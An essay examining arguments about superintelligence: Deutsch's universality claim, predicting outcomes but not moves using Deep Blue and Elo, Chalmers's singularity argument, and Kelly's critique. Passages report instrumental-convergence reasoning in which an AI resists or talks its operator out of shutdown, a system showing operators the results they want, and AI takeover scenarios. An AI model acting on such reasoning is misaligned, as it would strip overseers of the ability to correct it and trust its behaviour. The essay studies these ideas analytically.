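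This is a fair demand of anyone who says that a particular problem is closed to us, and Boudry and colleagues make much the same demand of McGinn. But Deutsch himself claims that no such problems exist, and he can't establish that just by finding fault with opposing claims. He also wrote in 2012 that no brain on Earth was close to knowing what brains do to achieve their abilities. If we can't yet describe the program, we can't have checked that it is universal.

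In his comparison with number systems, according to *Book Review*, Deutsch points out that Roman numerals become more awkward as numbers grow, while the ten modern digits can express any whole number. But people had to add signs to the digits to write a half, and more to write the square root of minus one. The digits are universal only for whole numbers, a range that mathematicians can define exactly. Computation also has an exact definition, but nobody has defined the range of all possible explanations, so there is no comparable claim about people to prove. Deutsch is more cautious on this point than his conclusion suggests. He allows in the book that there could be several levels of universality, and says he only tentatively assumes that humans reached them all in one jump.

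Deutsch might be right that no mind is better than ours in kind even if he is wrong about how far explanation reaches, because every other mind might share our deepest limits. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, the journalist John Horgan quotes him as saying that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". Horgan thinks that some mysteries will remain, such as why there is something rather than nothing, and that superintelligent machines would be as baffled by their own existence as we are by ours.

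### One second of machine time

Suppose a processor does 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person with a pencil does one. The person would need about 32 million years to repeat one second of the processor's work. If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly and never slept, they would need about 35 hours. An hour of the processor's work would take them about 14 years, and they would be in the same position as the child with her ones and zeros.

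Deutsch acknowledges practical limits. When he told Patel that brains can run any program, he added that he didn't "really mean any", because people die and some problems would take longer than the age of the universe. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* argues that he gives these limits too little weight. All universal computers can do the same things in theory, but nobody concludes from this that they are all equally good.

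His best reply is that understanding doesn't require repeating every step. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, he writes that it depends on having the right concepts and theories, and that one fairly simple theory can cover an infinity of facts. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes a machine about a million steps. But anyone can see that the numbers form 500,000 pairs, such as 1 and 1,000,000 or 2 and 999,999, and that each pair adds up to 1,000,001. The total is therefore 500,000 times 1,000,001, or 500,000,500,000, and a person who has seen this understands the total better than someone who did all the additions.

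This works when there is a short explanation to find. Most long strings of digits have no description much shorter than themselves for any mind, so a superintelligence would have no advantage over us there. The hard cases for Deutsch are in between. An explanation might have 10,000 simple parts and depend on how they all affect one another. A person who considered one pair of parts a second, eight hours a day, would need nearly five years to go through all 50 million or so pairs, and would have forgotten most of them by the end. A mind that could hold all the parts at once might simply see why the conclusion was true. Paper gives people more memory, but they still have to read it a little at a time. We don't know how many important explanations are like this.

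Deutsch also expects the speed gap to close. In his 2019 essay he calls it a fallacy to think that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on better hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought. His argument depends on when the technology reaches people. Running a program on a faster chip is probably easier than connecting the chip usefully to a living brain. If the brain add-ons came ten years later, a mind running a thousand times faster than ours would have had 10,000 years of thought by then.

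Whether it matters to a planner that people could understand something in principle depends mostly on how long a decision stays open. Suppose a superintelligence advises a city to change its water treatment within a week, for reasons that an engineer would need nine years to learn. Her ability to learn them would be of little help to the council. A decision about where to bury nuclear waste can stay open much longer. If the waste can still be retrieved, an explanation that arrives twenty years late could lead people to move it.

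### Patel's objection and the limits of interest

Patel pressed Deutsch on whether all humans can even understand what the cleverest humans do. He said that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, which means they can't do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether such a person could have created the theory of quantum computing.

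Deutsch replied that such a large group couldn't all have defective hardware. He thinks they lack knowledge, culture and the wish to go through a great deal of learning. His example was the podcaster Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it, though nothing about his brain prevents him. When some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

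Patel then cited identical twins adopted by different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that something unmeasured might be responsible, perhaps how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, in response to some feature that twins share. Patel pointed out that parents would then have to respond reliably to a feature that researchers had never identified.

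Patel's argument is stronger here. Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, but he could have picked almost any other age or feature for his own. He offered it only to show that the twin studies don't rule out other causes, though. Inherited differences in test scores also wouldn't refute his view, because someone who learns slowly might still understand the same things with more time.

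Even if our understanding is limited only by interest, it is still limited. If a superintelligence's theory takes nine years to learn, someone has to want to spend that long on it. A government could pay people to study it, which is easier than redesigning their brains. But most of the public would have to take the students' word for what they had learned.

### What a planner could conclude

If Deutsch is right, a planner can rule out the possibility that a superintelligence will act for reasons no human could ever follow. It would then make sense to insist on explanations and to fund the teaching and tools people need to follow them, since no explanation would be permanently beyond human understanding. There would also be less reason to leave problems to a later intelligence, because no problem would require a better kind of mind, though a faster one might solve many of them sooner.

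Deutsch draws the more radical conclusion that AGIs would be people, dangerous in the way that humans are, and that the way to avoid disaster is to give them full human rights and bring them up as members of an open society. A summary of his talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* includes the claim that trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery. A planner who accepted this would have to abandon many proposals for controlling AGIs because of a claim about explanation that nobody has proved.

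Minds equal to ours in kind could still be dangerous. In the Oxford Martin School essay, Deutsch notes that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm if they turn to evil. He means this to show that the danger is old. But societies have dealt with such people when they were few and thought at human speed. A planner would have to prepare for a great many such minds thinking much faster.

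The view also doesn't help anyone forecast what a superintelligence will think. Deutsch holds that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew today which law of physics would be discovered tomorrow would already have discovered it. He likewise says that without running an AGI program, nobody can prove what it won't eventually think. So even a planner who fully agreed with him could expect to understand a greater mind's new ideas only after it had them.

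## The view that we can predict what a greater mind achieves but not how

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of university slides on computer chess. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov. Like the novice watching a grandmaster, they couldn't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, because that would have required playing as well as it did. But they knew what it would try to do, because they had written it to look for moves that lead to won positions.

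Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will get. The term is named after Vinge, but the idea conflicts with his stronger statements, and the entry explicitly rejects the claim that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

The programmers could have predicted Deep Blue's moves by running a second copy of the program. But then they would also have had a player as strong as Deep Blue, so the programmers and their copy together still fit the rule that predicting a player's moves requires playing at least as well. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that AI is unpredictable in a way that better methods cannot fix. The Deep Blue case supports this claim about moves, but it doesn't show that outcomes are unpredictable too.

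Much of this thinking comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. In his early essay *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn the friend will make, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He would predict the same thing if they started from another part of the city, even though the turns would be different.

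We can also predict what a simple machine will achieve without predicting how. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can't say when the boiler will come on tonight, because that depends on the weather and on who leaves a window open. But they can say how warm the room will be, because the thermostat compensates for both. The prediction fails if the night is too cold for the boiler to keep up, so it depends on how fast the boiler can heat the room compared with how fast the room loses heat. Similar predictions about minds depend on how capable the mind is compared with the obstacles it faces.

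### RandomBlue

Arbital describes an imaginary chess player that shows how unusual this kind of knowledge is. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which one it will play, you can give each of them 5% and still be well calibrated, meaning that the moves you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time.

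Suppose someone builds RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. If you would have given a rook move a 30% chance, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time.

Your forecast of the next move must be the same for RandomBlue as for Deep Blue, but you should expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. RandomBlue's only skill comes from your forecasts, and it plays worse than you because you would always play the move you thought best, while it sometimes plays moves you thought were terrible. If you give such moves a total probability of 5% on each turn, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of playing at least one of them in 40 moves.

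The two players also differ in what you can learn from a surprising move. Suppose you assign a 70% probability to a queen move and 1% to a bishop sacrifice. You think your opponent would have an 80% chance of winning after the queen move, but only 10% after the sacrifice. Then your opponent plays the sacrifice.

If the opponent is RandomBlue, it picked the move at random, with a one-in-a-hundred chance, and you learn nothing new about the position. You still think the sacrifice is a blunder, so you are pleased. But Deep Blue chooses the move it calculates is most likely to win. It must have rated the sacrifice above the queen move, so you have overlooked something and should now put its chance of winning at about 80% or higher.

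This reasoning depends on how far you trust Deep Blue's calculations, and even the best programs make mistakes. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an online essay, discusses positions that Stockfish, a modern program much stronger than any human, misjudges. In one, Stockfish recommended a line that led only to a draw, because it failed to detect that its extra material would never produce a win. So a surprising move from a strong program could be an error. But Stockfish still beats every human, presumably because such positions are too rare to save them.

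### How the same forecasts can give different winners

Two players can have the same probabilities on every move but different chances of winning. Two marbles falling through rows of pegs can't differ in this way, because the chances of bouncing left or right at each peg determine the chance of landing in each slot at the bottom.

In principle, you could do the same for chess. The probability of a whole game is the probability of its first move, times the probability of the second move given the first, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of all the games that Deep Blue wins would give you its chance of winning. You would get the same total for RandomBlue, because each game would have the same probability as it does for Deep Blue.

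But nobody can do this sum, because there are far too many possible games. It would require logical omniscience, which means knowing everything that follows from what you already know. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from any position, but you can't work out all their consequences. So you base your belief that Deep Blue will win on its record and on what its makers designed it to do, but your forecasts of its moves on your own weak grasp of the position. These beliefs conflict, but you can't calculate enough to find exactly where.

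A logically omniscient person would notice this and correct the forecasts. They would also know the best move in every position, so Deep Blue would no longer be the better player. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares describe a stronger player as someone who knows more truths about what the rules imply (*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The weaker player therefore learns a new fact about chess from each surprising move, even though both players already knew all the rules.

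### Forty guesses and one result

Suppose a club player can guess 30% of a much stronger opponent's moves, and that the opponent makes 40 moves in a game. If each guess is independent of the others, the chance of guessing them all is

0.3⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻²¹,

or about one in 800 billion billion.

The 30% is an assumption, but it seems reasonable. Yosha Chess' *Oracle*, a blog post about software that predicts human moves, reports that in one comparison amateurs played Stockfish's top-ranked move 39% of the time. At that rate, the chance of guessing all 40 moves is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Even someone who guessed nine moves in ten correctly would guess all 40 only about 1.5% of the time.

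The result is much easier to predict. Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the gap between two ratings gives an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a rating gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the higher-rated player's expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%. A gap of 400 points gives 91%, and equal ratings give 50%. The formula is crude for very large gaps, but the higher-rated player would still usually win.

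So the same club player can be 99% sure of the result while having practically no chance of predicting the moves. But the result is easier to predict partly because a chess game can end in only three ways. Predicting the exact final position would be about as hopeless as predicting the moves.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions. But he points out that the prediction can still be false, which gives content to the belief that Kasparov is the better player. In his example, Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. He can express his belief that Kasparov is better only by assigning a higher probability to Kasparov winning.

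In chess, predicting who will win is enough, because the positions of the other pieces don't matter after checkmate. A government that asked a superhuman economist to bring down inflation might be right to expect inflation to fall. But it would also want to know how many people would lose their jobs, and it couldn't learn that from the prediction.

### When the prediction holds

To make the airport prediction, Yudkowsky has to know that his friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. If the friend wanted the passenger to miss the flight, knowing the streets would make him better at causing that. The more skilful someone is, the better we can predict the result from their aim, but we have to know the aim.

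The gap in skill also has to be large. A 50-point advantage in Elo rating gives an expected score of only about 57% in a single game, but in a match of 100 games without draws, the same player would come out ahead about nine times in ten. Commenters on the online post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* disagreed about whether real life is more like the single game or the match. One thought that the "game of life" is so complicated that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive. Another replied that real events are so uncertain that an advantage helps only on average over a long time, and might not matter in a single struggle for world domination. Given the Elo figures, both could be right, because a small advantage matters much more in a conflict made up of many separate contests than in one decided by a single contest.

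The activity has to reward skill, too. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* contrasts rich problems, where more thinking keeps producing better solutions, with problems where it doesn't. One kind of poor problem has a single good solution and gives no hint of where to look for it. A safe with a six-digit code that allows three attempts is an example. A superintelligence that tried codes at random would have three chances in a million, like anyone else. (AI Impacts, a research group, argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaotic systems also give diminishing returns to intelligence.)

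Finally, the view holds only where people don't already know the best way to play. Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and two perfect players always draw. A superintelligence couldn't do better than a draw against someone who had learned this, and that person could predict its moves quite well, since only a few avoid losing.

But real situations can offer more options than they seem to. Arbital notes that tic-tac-toe against a human is a different problem from the abstract game, because a player could distract or bribe the human. A burglar who can't guess the code to a safe might phone the owner and pretend to be from the bank. Before we rely on a problem leaving no room for skill, we have to be sure that the more intelligent side will treat it as the same problem.

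### Predicting the means when the goal is unknown

Arbital argues that people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do even without knowing what it wants, because certain steps are useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For example, travellers going to different countries all want money and a passport, so someone at a railway station can predict that they will guard their wallets without knowing where they are going.

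Arbital's example is a giant alien machine. If we found one, we could guess that any metal pipes were there because the builders needed something hard that would keep its shape, and that any superconducting cables carried electricity efficiently. We might conclude that the builders were far more intelligent than we are without having any idea what the machine was for.

The best-known application is to off-switches. Suppose an AI system chooses its actions by predicting their consequences, and knows that it runs on a computer that people can switch off and that it can do nothing more towards its goal once they do. Whatever the goal is, actions that keep the computer running will tend to score better than actions that don't. *Advanced agent properties* adds that forbidding one such action may only lead the system to the next best one still allowed. For example, a system that can't disable the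 switch might persuade the operator not to press it.

This argument requires a system that plans and has a goal that still matters after the switch is pressed, but it doesn't require the system to fear being switched off. A system whose only goal is to finish a calculation in the next ten seconds gains little from staying on for a year. The predicted steps also usually help, but not always. Chess players usually protect their queen because it helps them win, but sometimes they win by giving it away, and stronger players are better at seeing when. Predictions about how a more capable mind will act are therefore less reliable than predictions about what it will achieve, because it will find more of the exceptions.

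People might try to infer a system's goal from its behavior. Arbital suggests that if the results of an agent's past actions have a short description, we can guess that those results are its goal and expect more of the same. That would work well for Deep Blue. It is riskier with a system that understands people because, as *Advanced agent properties* warns, the system might work out which results its operators want to see and produce them for that reason.

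We also can't infer a mind's goals from its great ability. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page from their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predicting the world from steering it. Minds that are very good at prediction will tend to agree, because there is only one world to predict, but minds that are very good at steering may pursue completely different goals.

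### How Yudkowsky and Soares use the argument

Yudkowsky and Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, though they admit they can't say how. Quirk explains in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* that their introduction separates "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Nobody can say which numbers a person will choose for a lottery ticket or which will come up, but we can be very confident that the ticket won't win. Similarly, we know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though nobody can say where each molecule will go.

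They treat a contest with a superintelligence as another easy call. Their main example is Stockfish, whose moves they couldn't predict although they would have no doubt that it would beat them. The smarter an AI is, they write, the harder it is to predict its exact actions, and the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". The middle of the book tells a detailed story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. But *Resources for Part II*, also on the website, states that the story "isn't a prediction", and that the future could go in many other ways. That is consistent with their argument, which needs only the ending. (How much detail a scenario should have is a separate matter for planners.)

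Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They argue that training AI systems to succeed at tasks also trains them to "want" things, in the limited sense in which Stockfish wants to win, but that developers can't choose exactly what the systems will want. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and it produced people who like ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce, in the same way, a superintelligence with strange purposes that would see little use in keeping humans around. They think it would then defeat us as easily as a modern army would defeat cavalry from 1825.

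Deep Blue supports only part of this argument. It gives us reason to expect that a sufficiently capable system will get what it aims at, if the other conditions hold. But Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will be able to choose a superintelligence's goal. So they need a separate argument that whatever it aims at will be bad for us.

That argument resembles predicting that a lottery ticket will lose. The ticket almost certainly loses because nearly all the possible draws are losing ones, although nobody is trying to make it lose. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suppose that few of the goals that training might produce would leave room for human beings. Instrumental convergence makes this more plausible, since a system with almost any large goal could use the energy and materials that people depend on. But training doesn't pick goals at random. Kraus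 notes that engineers can pause training, test the system and make changes, which nobody could do with evolution. Whether the outcome is easy to predict depends on how well those interventions work, which the chess example doesn't show.

### Whether chess is a good model

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book in the newsletter Understanding AI, makes the most direct attack on the comparison with chess. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. But a general doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are, and battles rarely go as either side planned. The review argues that even very clever people have to learn what works in the real world by trial and error, which takes time and resources.

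The airport example answers part of this. The friend doesn't know where the traffic will be, but he still arrives because he can change his route. A planner can therefore succeed without complete information if new information comes in time to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case about biochemistry in material that Kraus summarises. They expect a superintelligence to run advanced simulations, learn as much as possible from existing data, design its technology to work despite any remaining uncertainty, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make something as ambitious as microscopic self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately more capable than people. How far skill can overcome such limits depends on research and materials, which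 chess doesn't involve.

Understanding AI also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody could have predicted the results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail, "no matter how clever you are". Yet they guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. These claims are easier to reconcile than the review suggests, because a designer can choose a design whose behavior she can predict, while a forecaster has to predict whatever evolution produces. But a designed organism still has to live among organisms that evolved, so the designer can't avoid all the complexity that the forecaster faces.

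Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas governments and large companies would start with far more resources than a rogue AI. According to the review, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but political leaders kept control of the war and the scientists gained little power. This is weak evidence about a hostile AI, since there is no sign that Fermi or Turing tried to take over. But it does show that turning an idea into a bomb took factories and money that only a government could provide.

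*Advanced agent properties* suggests that enough skill can make up for fewer resources. A superhuman player of the board game Go might beat the best human even after giving the human a two-stone head start. By analogy, a sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month starting with $1,000, or defeat the world's armies with a machine for making proteins and a 72-hour head start. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* emphasises the opposite possibility, that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary person beat a superintelligence. Go players know roughly how much a two-stone handicap matters because they have played many handicap games. Nobody has measured how much an army would matter against a superintelligence, so we can't infer from the analogy whether the AI's disadvantage would be small enough to overcome.

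The review's last objection is that a person playing against a chess program can get about an even chance by running their own copy and making the moves it recommends. People could likewise ask other AI systems for help against a rogue one. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to steer those systems well enough to keep them on our side, and that the systems might cooperate with one another and exclude us. Kraus answers that alignment could be easier than they think, and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

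The critic's argument here also depends on chess. A copy of Stockfish is useful because everyone knows it will try to win for whoever is running it. An AI adviser with unknown goals might give excellent advice or be working for the other side. There are some grounds for the review's confidence, since developers can already change how AI models behave through instructions and further training, and the review predicts that they will still be able to. It also predicts that rival companies will match the first superhuman system within months. If both predictions are right, the contest would be between the best AI and people helped by the second-best. With only a small gap between the two AIs, we would have no more reason to be confident that people would lose than that they would win.

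## The argument that something better than human intelligence could replace it

Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast about a contest with a superintelligence assumes that a mind far more capable than ours can exist. Defenders of this assumption often start with the brain, a physical organ with measurable limits that performs functions such as remembering, planning and recognising faces. For each function, we can describe a device that would do it better. So, the argument goes, we can conceive of a better replacement for human intelligence even if we can't picture any of its thoughts. Campbell's objection to Vinge's story doesn't apply, because the argument describes the replacement only by what it does.

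### Replacing the brain part by part

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky applied this reasoning to the whole body. He described hearts as pumps and muscles as motors, and expected engineers to replace them all eventually. The brain is a special case because someone who exchanged it for another would lose the knowledge and processes that make them who they are, so its replacement parts would have to do what the old ones did.

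Minsky gives more evidence for the limits of memory than for any other human limit. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research reviewed experiments that tested how much people remembered of texts, pictures and music. People never retained more than about two bits a second for any extended period, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Someone who kept this up for 12 hours a day would store about three billion bits in 100 years, less than a compact disc could hold in 1994. At that rate, memorising the complete works of Shakespeare would take at least four years. Minsky admits that the experiments don't much resemble real life, and that nobody has a good estimate of how much information a skill such as skiing requires.

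He argues that engineers wouldn't need to copy every detail of a brain. Living systems have evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside the smaller systems they depend on. If a new part affects the other parts in the same important ways as the old one did, the brain should work as before. Injuries suggest that the brain has fairly distinct parts, since one injury can destroy a person's memory for animal names and another can leave someone unable to make long-range plans.

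This argument supports an equal replacement better than a superior one. Suppose surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that recalls past events with a device that has the same effects on the rest of her brain. She notices no difference. They then upgrade the device so that it recalls everything. Its effects on the other parts have changed, so Minsky's reason for expecting her brain to keep working no longer applies. Details of every dinner she has ever eaten might overwhelm the parts that pick out what is relevant. Minsky warns that too many indiscriminate connections would "turn a mind to mush". The surgeons could upgrade the other parts to cope, but by then they would be designing a new kind of mind.

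### Whether people are near the ceiling

Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, lists advantages that a machine could have over a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second at most, and a machine can send them about four million times faster. The skull limits how many neurons a brain can have, but a machine could be the size of a building or a city. Muehlhauser also expects machines to be able to inspect and edit their own thinking, which people can hardly do. This last advantage looks less certain now, because developers train large models instead of writing them line by line, and even the developers find the trained models hard to understand.

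Why human intelligence is limited matters more than how many limits it has. Muehlhauser attributes these limits to the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can fit through the birth canal. Thinking requires neither, so our limits don't show how intelligent something else could be.

The range of human ability is weaker evidence. The best mathematicians prove theorems that most people could not, using brains of roughly ordinary size and energy consumption. This shows that intelligence can exceed the human average, but the best people might still be close to the limit. Minsky suspected that our species had reached a plateau. He wrote that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as quickly as everyone else, and he asked whether Einstein was really a better scientist than Archimedes.

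Muehlhauser also thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow, and writes that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. But we can infer little from this about how intelligent something could be, because members of a species share a design, and we would expect them to cluster whether or not much better designs exist.

Minsky didn't think the plateau would apply to machines. In a passage that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes, he called it unreasonable to think that they could become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop.

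### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a more careful argument that they wouldn't stop. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (A critic writing for IEET complained that Chalmers refused to define these terms in a talk, but the paper does define them.) The argument is:

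1. AI will exist before long, unless what Chalmers calls a defeater prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. First, if the brain is a machine, a close enough simulation of it would behave much like a person and so would count as AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck.

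Some critics deny that a computer could reproduce human thinking. Chalmers replies that they often still regard the brain as some kind of mechanism. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can imitate. If so, engineers could try to build a machine that uses the same processes. Chalmers's argument would face a more serious problem if a non-physical mind helped control the brain, but he sees little evidence that one does.

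The second premise depends on how people first produce AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since parents can't get cleverer children just by getting better at reproduction. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation is only more like the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because programmers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers thinks AI will either come from an extendible method or soon help people find one.

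The third premise is a version of Good's argument that better machines would design better machines. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designed a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine would still build a better one, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

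Even if each machine can improve on the last, the process leads to superintelligence only if the gains are large enough, and Chalmers has no measurements of them. He finds proportionality plausible because, he says, small differences in design ability have large effects even among people. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. But one famous success is weak evidence for a rule that has to hold over dozens of generations of machines.

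Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build AI could do this. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because if gains shrink quickly enough, the third premise itself is false.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles involve motivation. Governments might ban the research, or AI+ systems might realise that creating successors is not in their interests. When he raised the idea of a ban at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. His conclusion is therefore partly a forecast about decisions, some of which planners will make.

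### What conceiving of something proves

Philosophers distinguish two senses of conceivability. Something is negatively conceivable if we can find no contradiction in the idea of it, and positively conceivable if we can imagine a coherent situation in which it exists.

Something can be conceivable in either sense and still be impossible in practice. For about two thousand years, geometers tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. They saw no contradiction in the task, but in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved it impossible. Filmgoers can follow a story about a spaceship that travels faster than light, but as far as physicists know, nobody could build one.

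A human-like mind that runs a million times faster than ours is positively conceivable, because we can imagine the ordinary thoughts that would fill its day. A mind that is better in kind is harder to conceive of, because we can imagine the theorems it proves and the arguments it wins but not the thinking behind them. We can say only that we have noticed no contradiction in the idea of such thinking, and we might have missed one.

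The argument therefore depends mostly on its physical premises. We know from our own brains that matter can be arranged to think as well as we do, much as people knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly. We also know from calculators and chess programs that machines can far surpass people at particular tasks. But we have no natural example of a mind that is better than the best people at nearly everything. To show that such a mind is possible, the argument needs evidence that our limits come from our skulls and neurons, and that machines can escape them without running into other limits that are just as tight. Picturing a superintelligence vividly is no substitute for that evidence, which could persuade even someone who can't picture one at all.

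### Whether there is anything to be "above"

Kevin Kelly (2017), a technology writer, argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He complains that people treat it like loudness, as something we could keep turning up. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, and nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are different from ours but not above them.

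Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines together can beat people at any physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. He predicts the same for AI.

The argument from the brain's functions has a gap. We may be able to describe a better device for each function, but it doesn't follow that one device could be better at all of them. Similarly, some specialist could beat the decathlon champion in each event, but there may be nobody who could beat the champion in all ten.

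Specialized programs could be combined, though. A sprinter's body can't also be a shot-putter's, but a computer system can contain a chess program, a translation program and a third program that decides which to use. Unlike a brain, the system doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Running the programs together would take energy and coordination, so there would still be trade-offs, but Kelly gives no evidence that these would always leave people ahead at something.

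He also asks why human intelligence couldn't already be the maximum. But he says himself that squirrels and calculators surpass us in some dimensions, so he could claim at most that no mind can surpass us in all of them at once. He also claims that only something like human tissue could think as we do in real time. That would be a problem for Minsky's proposal to copy brains, but a replacement could do the same work while thinking quite differently.

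Chalmers restates his argument without assuming an overall scale of intelligence on which, for example, dolphins and horses could be ranked. He picks an ability that can amplify itself, such as programming. If people can write a program that is better than they are at programming, it may be able to write a still better one. The argument also requires some other ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, to increase along with programming ability.

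The argument requires different abilities to be correlated. In people they generally are, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that this holds at best for one species. They expect AI to combine superhuman performance with surprising errors, sometimes within a single field, so a high score on an IQ test wouldn't show that a machine was good at much else. Chalmers agrees that how far abilities are correlated is an open question.

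### A single score and its weights

It is possible to define a single scale precisely. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that pays a dollar for guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its intelligence is the weighted sum

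Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its score in environment μ, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate (provided its rewards never total more than 1). K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

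Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want the measure to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Anyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but we would think it odd to bet on 58.

Suppose there are only three environments:

| Environment | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
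| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Agent A's total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.525. Agent B's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.70. B is more intelligent by this measure, though it does only half as well as A in the third environment. So even if Kelly is right that minds have different strengths, it can still make sense to call one better overall.

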